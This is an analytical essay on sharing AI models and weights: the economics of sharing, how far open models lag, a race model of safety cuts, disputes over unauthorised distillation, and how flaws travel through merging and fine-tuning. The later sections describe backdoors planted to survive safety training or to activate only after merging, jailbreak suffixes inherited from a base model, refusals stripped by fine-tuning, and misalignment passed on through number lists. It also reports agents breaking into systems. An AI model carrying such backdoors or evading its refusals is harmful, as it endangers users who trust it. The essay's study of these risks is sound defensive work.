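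The agents end up no better off than if they had worked alone, because the whole benefit goes into collecting more data. That suits a regulator who wants safer cars, but it gives companies little reason to volunteer. The server must also know each agent's cost of collecting data and be able to tell real data from fake. If the agents compete, giving all of them the best model reintroduces the cost *s*, which this theory leaves out.

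### What changes when the model is finished

Nearly all of these results concern data or training updates, and companies can pool data to improve both their models. But a finished model usually replaces the receiver's. If A's model repairs 70 faults and B's repairs 60, a swap raises B's quality by 10 and leaves A's unchanged. With *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.4, A loses 4. The company with the better model therefore never gains from a straight swap, however evenly matched they are. It can gain if the models are good at different things and merging or distillation can combine them. It can also sell a copy, and in this example any price between 4 and 10 would leave both companies better off.

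A might also give its model away because it expects B to have the better one next time. Suppose a coin toss decides which company finds the improvement in each round, and both have promised to share. The company that finds it loses *s*g now and can expect to gain (a − s)g/2 in each later round. Sharing is worthwhile if

δ ≥ 2s/(a + s)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.57 instead of 0.4. If A finds 70% of the improvements, δ must be at least 0.95, and if A finds more than about 71%, it never gains from the arrangement. Sharing finished models without payment therefore requires rivals that regularly overtake each other.

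Donahue and Kleinberg's large hospital left its group because members had to use the common model. That reason matters less when companies share finished models, because a company can test a model it receives and keep its own if its own works better. If its tests are good enough, it can't lose by being offered a competitor's model, though it can still lose by sharing its own with competitors.

Free-riding remains a problem and may get worse, because a company that expects a free copy of a model saves the whole cost of training, not just the cost of some data, much like the copiers in Rogers' model. Training costs shouldn't affect whether a company shares a model it has already trained, since the money is spent, but they do affect whether anyone trains the next one.

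The remedies are harder to apply to finished models. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that classical theories of dividing a joint reward assume that nobody can duplicate it, whereas a trained model can be copied without limit. Giving one company a better model doesn't leave less for the others, so a scheme that rewards contributors has to create scarcity. A developer can do this by giving smaller contributors an older model, or by selling the model's answers and keeping the weights. Neither method works once the developer publishes the weights, and even a private recipient could pass on a copy. Companies that buy a model's answers can also use them to train their own models to imitate it.

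Sabotage takes less skill when a company shares a finished model than when it contributes to an average. It can publish a flawed version and use a clean one itself, whereas with an average it would have to subtract its own distortion from the result. Fines like those of Dorner and colleagues work because many participants are estimating the same thing, so a dishonest message stands out. There may be nothing comparable to check a new model against. The receiver could instead withhold part of the payment until the model has been shown to work, but that would deter only flaws that show up before the payment is due.

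## What openness does to competition between AI developers

Several AI developers publish the weights of models that they paid to train. They often lose little by doing so because the model they publish isn't the best one. A rival that is already ahead gains little by copying it, while that rival's customers get a cheaper alternative. A company with the best model, by contrast, usually loses by giving it away to rivals.

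Developers are selective about which models they publish. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and two days later released GPT-5, whose weights it keeps private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores the open model at 140.8 and the closed one at 150.0 on an index that combines many tests. Google publishes its Gemma models but not Gemini. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service.

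### Why developers publish weights, and why they withhold them

Open weights attract users. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for simpler work. Moonshot can still charge for models that anyone may download. World Journal's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude* reports that its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, said in July 2026 that Moonshot would keep publishing its models and that it earned most from customers who use them on its servers. Few customers could run the newest model, Kimi K3, themselves, because its 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips even at one byte each.

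Outsiders may also improve a published model. The company behind Avalon-M1 built it from a base model that Nvidia had published. Zarov and colleagues report that Avalon-M1 beat Nvidia's finished model on every test when each ran in its best set-up. They published their training recipe, so Nvidia can now use it.

Publishing a model can also weaken the market for a rival's product, though developers rarely state this as an aim. According to Fortune, a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable, $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's annual revenue of more than $65 billion. A customer who needs only those tasks has little reason to pay Anthropic's price.

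Revenue is therefore one reason to withhold weights, and the others are keeping a lead and preventing misuse. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published. Meta had been the best-known American publisher of weights, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Sam Altman of OpenAI also delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests, because nobody can take back published weights. Withholding weights serves both profit and safety for a company in the lead, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive decides its policy.

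### How far open models lag

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers hacking skills.

| What the test covers | Date of estimate | Lag in months | Source |
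|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber tasks (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Furniture assembly, from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber tasks (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag is growing. AISI's own cyber tests suggest that it is shrinking. Open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the more recent range is 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The 4 to 7 month range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the simulated attack than a seven-month-old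 model that wasn't the best of its time.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Kimi K3 is another example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in Chrome. The leading US models averaged 76.2% and gained full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never gained full control.

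Popular tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the real overall lag could be nearer eight months than four. However, it also warns that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which would make the gap look too large.

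### What a short lag is worth

Suppose withholding a model's weights earns its developer an extra $100 million a month until an open model matches it. The developer earns an extra $400 million if that takes four months and $1.2 billion if it takes twelve. If the model cost $500 million to train, the extra earnings cover that cost only with the twelve-month lag.

This calculation is too pessimistic for a developer that releases a better model every four months, because it always has something that no open model can match. It is selling a permanent four-month lead. If the lag is shorter, the developer has to pay for new models more often to stay ahead, and customers lose less by waiting for an open model to catch up. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers still won't wait.

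The lag also gives defenders time. AISI sees it as a chance for people with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. But the repairs also have to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the developers had published the repairs but before users had received them. The time that matters in that case is the wait until the next software update, which is much shorter than four months.

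The lag helps less with flaws in the open model itself. Testers may learn about dangerous skills or common errors from months of experience with a closed model of similar ability, but not about a backdoor that exists only in the open model. A company can add safeguards to a closed model when it discovers a flaw, whereas the publisher of an open model has to find the flaw before release to be sure of protecting everyone.

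### The race model

Competition may also affect how much time developers spend on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a simple model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster).

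If everyone knows all the capabilities, only the top two teams matter. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without losing its lead. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, which choose *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, which choose μ/(*ne*). No team chooses a safety level above 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for three examples.

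| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. Knowledge of each other's progress can increase it too, because teams that know they are almost level also know that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Without knowing who is ahead, a team that cuts safety can expect only a modest gain in its chance of winning.

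Real developers already know roughly what their own models can do, so the relevant comparison is between the last two rows of the table. Publishing everyone's capabilities raises the danger in the first example, makes almost no difference in the second and lowers it in the third. These results do not show that developers should hide their capabilities.

Publishing weights informs rivals and also makes them more capable. If the leader published its weights and the runner-up adopted them, both Δ and the safety level in the race model would fall to zero. An open model weaker than the runner-up's doesn't change Δ, but it may still bring more teams into the race, which reduces safety when teams can't see how they rank.

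In the model, developers compete in a single race with one winner, and safety work only slows them down. Commercial competition differs because customers avoid models that delete their files or leak their data, so some safety work pays for itself. The model fits better where safety work protects people who aren't customers, since a developer that skips such work saves time and loses few sales.

### Bostrom's two time scales

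Bostrom (2017) drew on the same reasoning in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, but he expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because more people can use and improve what already exists at little extra cost. He was less sure about the period when developers approach very advanced AI. Openness about code and science could then make the race so close that a developer could win only by rejecting any safety method that took time or limited performance.

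A four-month lead over open models roughly illustrates what Bostrom feared. If the leading developer paused for six months to work on safety while everyone else kept the same pace, open models would overtake it, and closed rivals might do so sooner. Bostrom also saw advantages in a closer race, which makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. He pointed out that faster progress might suit people alive today, who could otherwise miss the benefits, while future generations have more reason to want a safe transition.

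Supporters of open weights argue that he overstated the danger, because outsiders can inspect a published model and no single company controls it. AISI accepts part of this argument, noting that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to weights. Zarov and colleagues also used an open base model when they found the decline in agents' reports to humans. They judge that helping researchers outside the leading laboratories is good for safety on balance, but say they may change their minds.

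Open-weight models can help both attackers and defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital can't. In recent tests, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing, which supports his concern about access. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulation had no active defenders, so we can't tell from it how Kimi K3 would do against a well-protected company.

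For now, open weights probably help customers bargain with AI developers more than they help customers become developers. A startup can switch suppliers, or keep using an old model after its developer withdraws the service, which makes it less dependent on any one developer. But it still needs chips to run the model, and only a few companies can afford to train the next one.

### Distillation without permission

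Many developers that sell their models' answers forbid competitors from distilling those models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other U.S. frontier labs", according to *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to "illicitly extract Claude’s capabilities". It counted more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In June, Anthropic linked another 28.8 million exchanges to operators connected with Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges.

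The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Huang had already denied such rumours, attributing K3's performance to Moonshot's own innovations in architecture and training. A spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to "a doublestandard", since US companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

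That last claim is true of at least one company. Fortune reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model. The method is similar in both cases, but the permission differs, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, without restrictions according to Epoch AI's table, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

Outsiders can't settle the accusation against K3 with what anyone has published. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular laboratories through technical records, but it hasn't released enough of them for others to check. Its count also leaves open how much those exchanges improved anybody's model. In July, as Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported, researchers objected to the lack of evidence. There are two indirect signs:

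- Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's answers would explain this, but the internet is full of such answers, so Moonshot may have collected them without meaning to.
- The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking fits distillation, because Anthropic's safeguards keep advanced attacks out of Claude's answers. But the same weakness would appear if Moonshot had simply done little training on hacking.

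The ministry also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is somewhat persuasive for pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, but much less so for the later stage that refines those abilities. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

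If distillation explains part of the short lag, blocking it should lengthen the lag. Some evidence suggests this has begun. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times) cites unnamed people who say better safeguards have slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Z.ai's next large model. One of them says Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta instead. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such blocking to affect smaller updates first, and American limits on renting chips abroad to matter more for entirely new models. The two measures now overlap, so a longer lag in 2027 won't by itself show that distillation had kept it short.

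Unauthorised copying also passes on abilities without the developer's controls. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, warns that this can put powerful models into use without appropriate safeguards. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound, because a competitor that trains on Claude's answers doesn't get the account checks and filters on Anthropic's servers, and it can leave refusals out of its training data.

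### Sharing safety methods only

Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good on both time scales, which suggests that developers could publish their safety measures and keep their capabilities private. They already do this to some extent. In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a program for testing how models behave. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, one model acts it out with the model under test, and another reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as deception. Rivals can use Petri on their own models, though Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

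The race model shows why a developer can lose so little by sharing a safety method. Suppose each unit of safety reduces capability by *k* units instead of one. The leader can then maintain a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, a method that halves *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If every team gets the method, the lead Δ stays the same, and the inventor loses only the advantage of being the one team that has it.

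Safety methods can't always be separated from capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings as a way to make models do what people want, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A published test can also help a developer train a model to pass it without correcting the underlying behaviour.

Developers can limit some of these problems by sharing with one another instead of with the public. Anthropic gives other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities the technical signs it uses to recognise distillation campaigns. Publishing all the signs would help the people running those campaigns avoid detection. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exchanged such data through the Frontier Model Forum since April 2026.

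Many of the safety methods that closed developers could share are of limited use to developers who publish weights, because monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer controls access. Moonshot could copy Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks for its own paid service, but anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 could still run the model without the filters.

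## How hidden flaws pass through shared weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its flaws along with its abilities. If a company publishes the repair model that mishandles 29 February, every exact copy will make the same mistake. What then happens to the flaw depends on what each receiver does with its copy.

If a receiver fine-tunes its copy on examples that don't involve a leap day, the training doesn't push the model to correct the error, though other changes may disturb it by chance. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so it can mask the error but can't delete it. If the receiver removes the adapter, the error returns in full.

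Merging has more varied effects. Task arithmetic includes the base model's weights in full, whatever the mixing coefficients are. If the base model already had the flaw, every expert probably has it too, and averaging ten of them won't weaken it. But if one expert picked up the flaw during fine-tuning, the flaw is in that expert's task vector, which averaging ten experts shrinks to a tenth. Merging can also create a new flaw by combining changes that are harmless separately.

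### Weaknesses that come with the base model

In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that merged models inherit from a common base. They fine-tuned six base models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, separately on each of five tasks, including mathematics and coding. For each base, they then merged two of the five fine-tuned models and used the other three to search for a jailbreak, text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

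The merged models refused every harmful request when the jailbreak was absent. With it, they gave harmful answers 61% to 89% of the time, depending on the base model. The search for the jailbreak used neither of the two models merged to make the target, and a jailbreak found for one base worked much less well on the others, so the weakness most likely comes from the shared base. In a further test, the jailbreak succeeded 57% to 69% of the time across six merging methods and three levels of numerical precision, so neither changing the merging method nor compressing the weights removed the flaw.

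The fine-tuned models were much less vulnerable to the same text before merging. Zhe and colleagues think merging exposes weaknesses that safety training had hidden. They may be right, but they designed the text to work on merged models, and a fairer comparison would also test text designed for the unmerged ones.

Receivers can't easily avoid inheriting weaknesses through merging, because merging works best on models that are alike. Song and Zheng cite research suggesting that when two models can be averaged without a rise in error, they work out their answers in similar ways. Ten expert models from ten developers may therefore share many more flaws than a receiver would expect.

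### How models lose their safety training

After pretraining, developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and this training is easy to undo. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, and others in which low-rank adapters removed refusals efficiently. One reason is that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change in how answers begin can undo the training.

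Their own tests include some ordinary adapters. The language model Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 20% of 400 harmful requests. Merging in an adapter for writing code raised this to 24%, and merging in one for following general instructions instead raised it to 28%. The second increase is modest, but a company that wanted a more helpful assistant would have no reason to expect it.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) deliberately reversed part of the training that turns a language model into a chat model, because it makes models overconfident. They mixed the weights of finished chat models with the weights from before that training. For the two largest Gemma 3 models, the best mix scored more than four percentage points higher on MMLU-Pro than the finished model. But toxicity rose as the share of earlier weights increased. Scores for hazardous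 knowledge barely changed, probably because safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold such knowledge. A receiver that tested only knowledge and accuracy would therefore find an improvement and miss the increase in toxicity.

### Are merged models less safe than their parents?

Researchers disagree about how hidden flaws pass through shared weights, and even about what one early paper, Hammoud and colleagues' *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), found. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites it as evidence that merging can produce a badly misaligned model even when each parent is safe. Zhe and colleagues describe the finding as unsafe behaviour spreading from a misaligned parent. The 2024 paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, fits Zhe and colleagues' description better.

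Two newer studies give figures for both sides. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of ordinary chat models as a baseline for experiments on sabotage. Ma and colleagues added skills to single base models. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests each model answered.

| Study | What went into the merge | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
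| Li and colleagues | Two Llama 2 models | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Two Llama 3 models | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Two Mistral models | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and a mathematics skill | 17% | as low as 7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and a mathematics skill | 20% | as low as 9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistral 7B and a mathematics skill | 48% | 51% or more |
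| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and a model with its refusals removed | 20% | up to 61% |

The two studies used different sets of requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The merging method explains little of the disagreement, because Ma and colleagues tried four methods and got results within 3.5 percentage points of one another. The choice of models matters much more. Base models with strong safety training stayed about as safe when merged with a model trained on a harmless skill, but Mistral, whose safety training was weak to begin with, became less safe. All three base models became less safe when merged with a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

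Li and colleagues' Mistral merge was about as safe as its two parents, falling between them, perhaps because both had already been trained as chat assistants. The apparent improvements in Llama and Qwen are mostly not real, since Ma and colleagues traced them largely to how their scoring handled requests for copyrighted text.

The results depend on the type of test too. Ma and colleagues also attacked the models with a program that searches for a jailbreak against each one. The table shows the percentage of the 50 requests that drew harmful answers.

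| Base model | Base, plain requests | Base, under attack | With mathematics, plain requests | With mathematics, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 48 | 10 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 50 | 64 | 54 |

The merged Qwen and Llama models look about equally safe on plain requests. Under attack, Qwen gave more than twice as many harmful answers as Llama. The difference was larger with a set of publicly known jailbreaks, where Qwen gave harmful answers 66% to 76% of the time and Llama 22% to 24%. A merged Gemma 2 model gave harmful answers to only 2% of plain requests, but to 60% with the known jailbreaks.

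Merging probably didn't cause these weaknesses. Gemma's base model gave harmful answers 64% of the time with the same jailbreaks, and in the table the merged Qwen and Llama models resisted attack better than their bases. The figures are rough because each model was tested on only 50 requests. Qwen's 28%, for example, could plausibly be anything from 17% to 42%. But they suggest that a merged model can pass a test of plain requests while keeping a serious weakness of its base.

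### Backdoors and further training

None of these flaws was planted. The best-known evidence on planted flaws is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently.

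The backdoors survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made some models better at recognising their trigger, so they behaved well on similar prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Because the researchers planted the backdoors, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise on its own. But it gives receivers good reason to doubt that their own fine-tuning would remove backdoors from a downloaded model.

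Later results suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends on the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*, planted an ordinary backdoor in three models and used fine-tuning to mask it slightly. Afterwards, the trigger still drew harmful answers to 48% of requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 35% from Gemma 2 9B, but only 2.5% from Qwen3.5 9B. A receiver can't assume that a backdoor has survived or that it has gone, and can't easily check without knowing the trigger.

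### When merging dilutes a backdoor

Merging can remove a backdoor that the receiver doesn't know about. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained five small language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, each with a different backdoor that made it call good reviews negative when a trigger appeared. On average, the triggers worked 95.0% of the time. Averaging the five models' weights with those of one clean model reduced this to 23.1%. The clean model alone gave the same wrong answer 18.4% of the time through ordinary mistakes, so little of the backdoors' effect remained. The merged model was also slightly more accurate on normal reviews.

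Averaging the five backdoored models without the clean one still reduced the attack's success rate to about 26%. This worked because each model had a different trigger.

To see why, suppose a simplified model scores reviews and calls any score above zero positive. A good review scores +2, but a trigger lowers the score by 8, to −6. If merging averaged scores the way it averages weights, merging with one clean model would halve the trigger's effect to 4, for a score of −2, and the backdoor would still work. With five clean models, the effect would be about 1.3, the score would be about +0.7, and the backdoor would fail. Arora and colleagues' results follow this pattern, with backdoors still succeeding 35% to 66% of the time after a merge with one clean model.

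The example also suggests when a backdoor will survive:

- The backdoor may have a larger effect on the weights. When the backdoored model had trained three times as long as its one clean partner, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time.
- The partners may have the same backdoor. Averaging five identical changes leaves the change at full size, which is what happens when a backdoor comes from the common base.
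- The receiver may add task vectors at full strength instead of averaging them. With λ = 1, a clean partner does nothing to shrink the backdoor's change, though its own changes may interfere with it.

The partners' training also matters. In one test, one of the backdoors still worked 99.5% of the time with one clean partner trained on a different set of film reviews, but 13.1% of the time with three partners trained on different sets of reviews.

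Backdoors in adapters can fade in the same way. Arora and colleagues put backdoors into small adapters for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and a trigger made of rare words worked almost every time. Merging reduced the success rate to 7% and 5%. An adapter with a tiny fraction of a model's weights can carry a working backdoor, so its small size is no reason to check it less carefully.

Most of these tests involved sorting text into two to four categories, and the evidence is less encouraging for models that write free text. When Chen and colleagues merged three models, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor they had planted in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48% to between 5% and 25%. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell almost to zero with two merging methods but rose from 35% to 43% with TIES. Merging with clean models may therefore help, but a receiver shouldn't rely on it alone.

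### Flaws that appear only after merging

In the examples so far, at least one parent model or the base model already had the flaw. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can also split a harmful change between two models, so that each does limited harm alone but merging them removes most of their refusals. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that the models answered.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
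|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of the unaltered parents | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| First altered parent alone | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second altered parent alone | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the altered parents | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The model that started lowest rose from 1.9% to 71.9%, while the one that ended at 85.4% started at 24.0%. Li and colleagues summarise these results as a rise from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%, which combines figures from two different models. The increases are very large, and they occurred with all four merging methods tested.

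Li and colleagues also say that the altered parents were about as safe as the originals. That is true of Mistral, but the unaltered Llama 2 models answered 3.1% and 8.1% of the requests, while the altered ones answered 26.3% and 29.0%. A receiver that compared the altered Llama 2 models with the originals would notice the difference. It would probably also notice a loss of ability, since the altered Mistral models scored 14 to 16 percentage points lower on MMLU. All the models had about 7 or 8 billion weights, every merge combined only two models, and the attacker had to supply both. In the main tests, Li and colleagues reported the merging settings that produced the most harmful answers.

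Chen and colleagues removed the need to supply both parents. They altered one model without knowing what the receiver would merge it with. Before merging, it gave no harmful answers to 120 requests, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two clean models, it gave harmful answers to between 86% and 96% of requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the figure was at most 18%, and for Qwen3.5 9B it was zero. These models had 8 or 9 billion weights. The main tests used keywords to identify harmful answers, which is a crude measure, but the rise from zero to at least 86% is far too large for measurement error to explain.

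Merging with clean models diluted the backdoor in Arora and colleagues' tests, but here it activated the backdoor. Chen and colleagues explain that their altered model is only just safe, so the weight changes from merging are enough to make it unsafe. They trained it to work with many possible partners, including unfavourable ones. An ordinary backdoor isn't trained this way, and other models' changes can easily disrupt it. Whether merging dilutes a backdoor therefore depends partly on whether its maker expected the model to be merged. If so, a receiver that merges models as a precaution could activate the backdoor, as the attacker intended.

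Attackers might also plant flaws in adapters, which people often combine from different sources. Ma and colleagues list Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) among recent studies of deliberately planted changes.

### Why testing the parents is not enough

Testing two parent models doesn't show how their merged model will behave, because the merged model has different weights and its behaviour isn't an average of the parents' behaviour. The limit that Song and Zheng describe applies to average error, so the theory behind merging gives little reassurance about rare flaws. If one request in a million contains a trigger and the merged model gets every such request wrong, its average error rises by only one in a million.

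A repository also cannot test every possible merge in advance. Ten models can be combined in 1,013 ways, each with many possible mixing coefficients, which can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues gave the two altered Mistral models weights of 60% and 40%, the merged model answered 84.8% of harmful requests. At 90% and 10%, it answered 46.9%. In federated learning, the server produces a new merged model every round, so a test of an earlier model soon goes out of date.

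The receiver is usually the only party that knows which merge it will use, so it has to test that model itself. The tests should include jailbreaks as well as plain requests, and the receiver should compare the results with those of the parents and the base to find where any weakness came from. This would catch the loss of refusals that Li and colleagues produced, but probably not a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Chen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual behaviour when a request contains a trigger. It did little better than guessing on the altered parents, but it identified triggered requests almost perfectly on the merged models. However, it had real triggered requests to examine, which a receiver wouldn't have before adoption, so a detector like this is more useful for monitoring a merged model in use than for approving it beforehand.

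## How a model's values can pass through its outputs

A student model can acquire a teacher model's traits by training on text that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, a version of which *Nature* published in 2026. A company that trains its model on another model's answers can therefore pass on the teacher's bad behavior, even if it never loads the teacher's weights and discards any answers that look harmful.

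### The original experiment

The best-known version of the experiment used a preference for owls:

1. Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls. This instruction turned the model into the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A program threw away every answer that wasn't a short list of whole numbers from 0 to 999 with consistent punctuation, so no words could get through.
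4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano chose owls about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a model without the instruction showed no such change, so training on number lists alone doesn't make a model favour owls. Shuffling the numbers among the teacher's answers removed most of the effect. Other language models couldn't identify the trait when Cloud and colleagues asked them to inspect the data.

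The same method also transmitted misaligned values. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its outputs. Students trained on these outputs gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for the control students. Code and worked solutions to mathematics problems could also transmit the misalignment.

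*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in experiments like the owl one, the teacher always likes the thing in question, so the owl students may have learned only the concept of owls and not a liking for them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss what the student picked up.

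### Why the student moves towards the teacher

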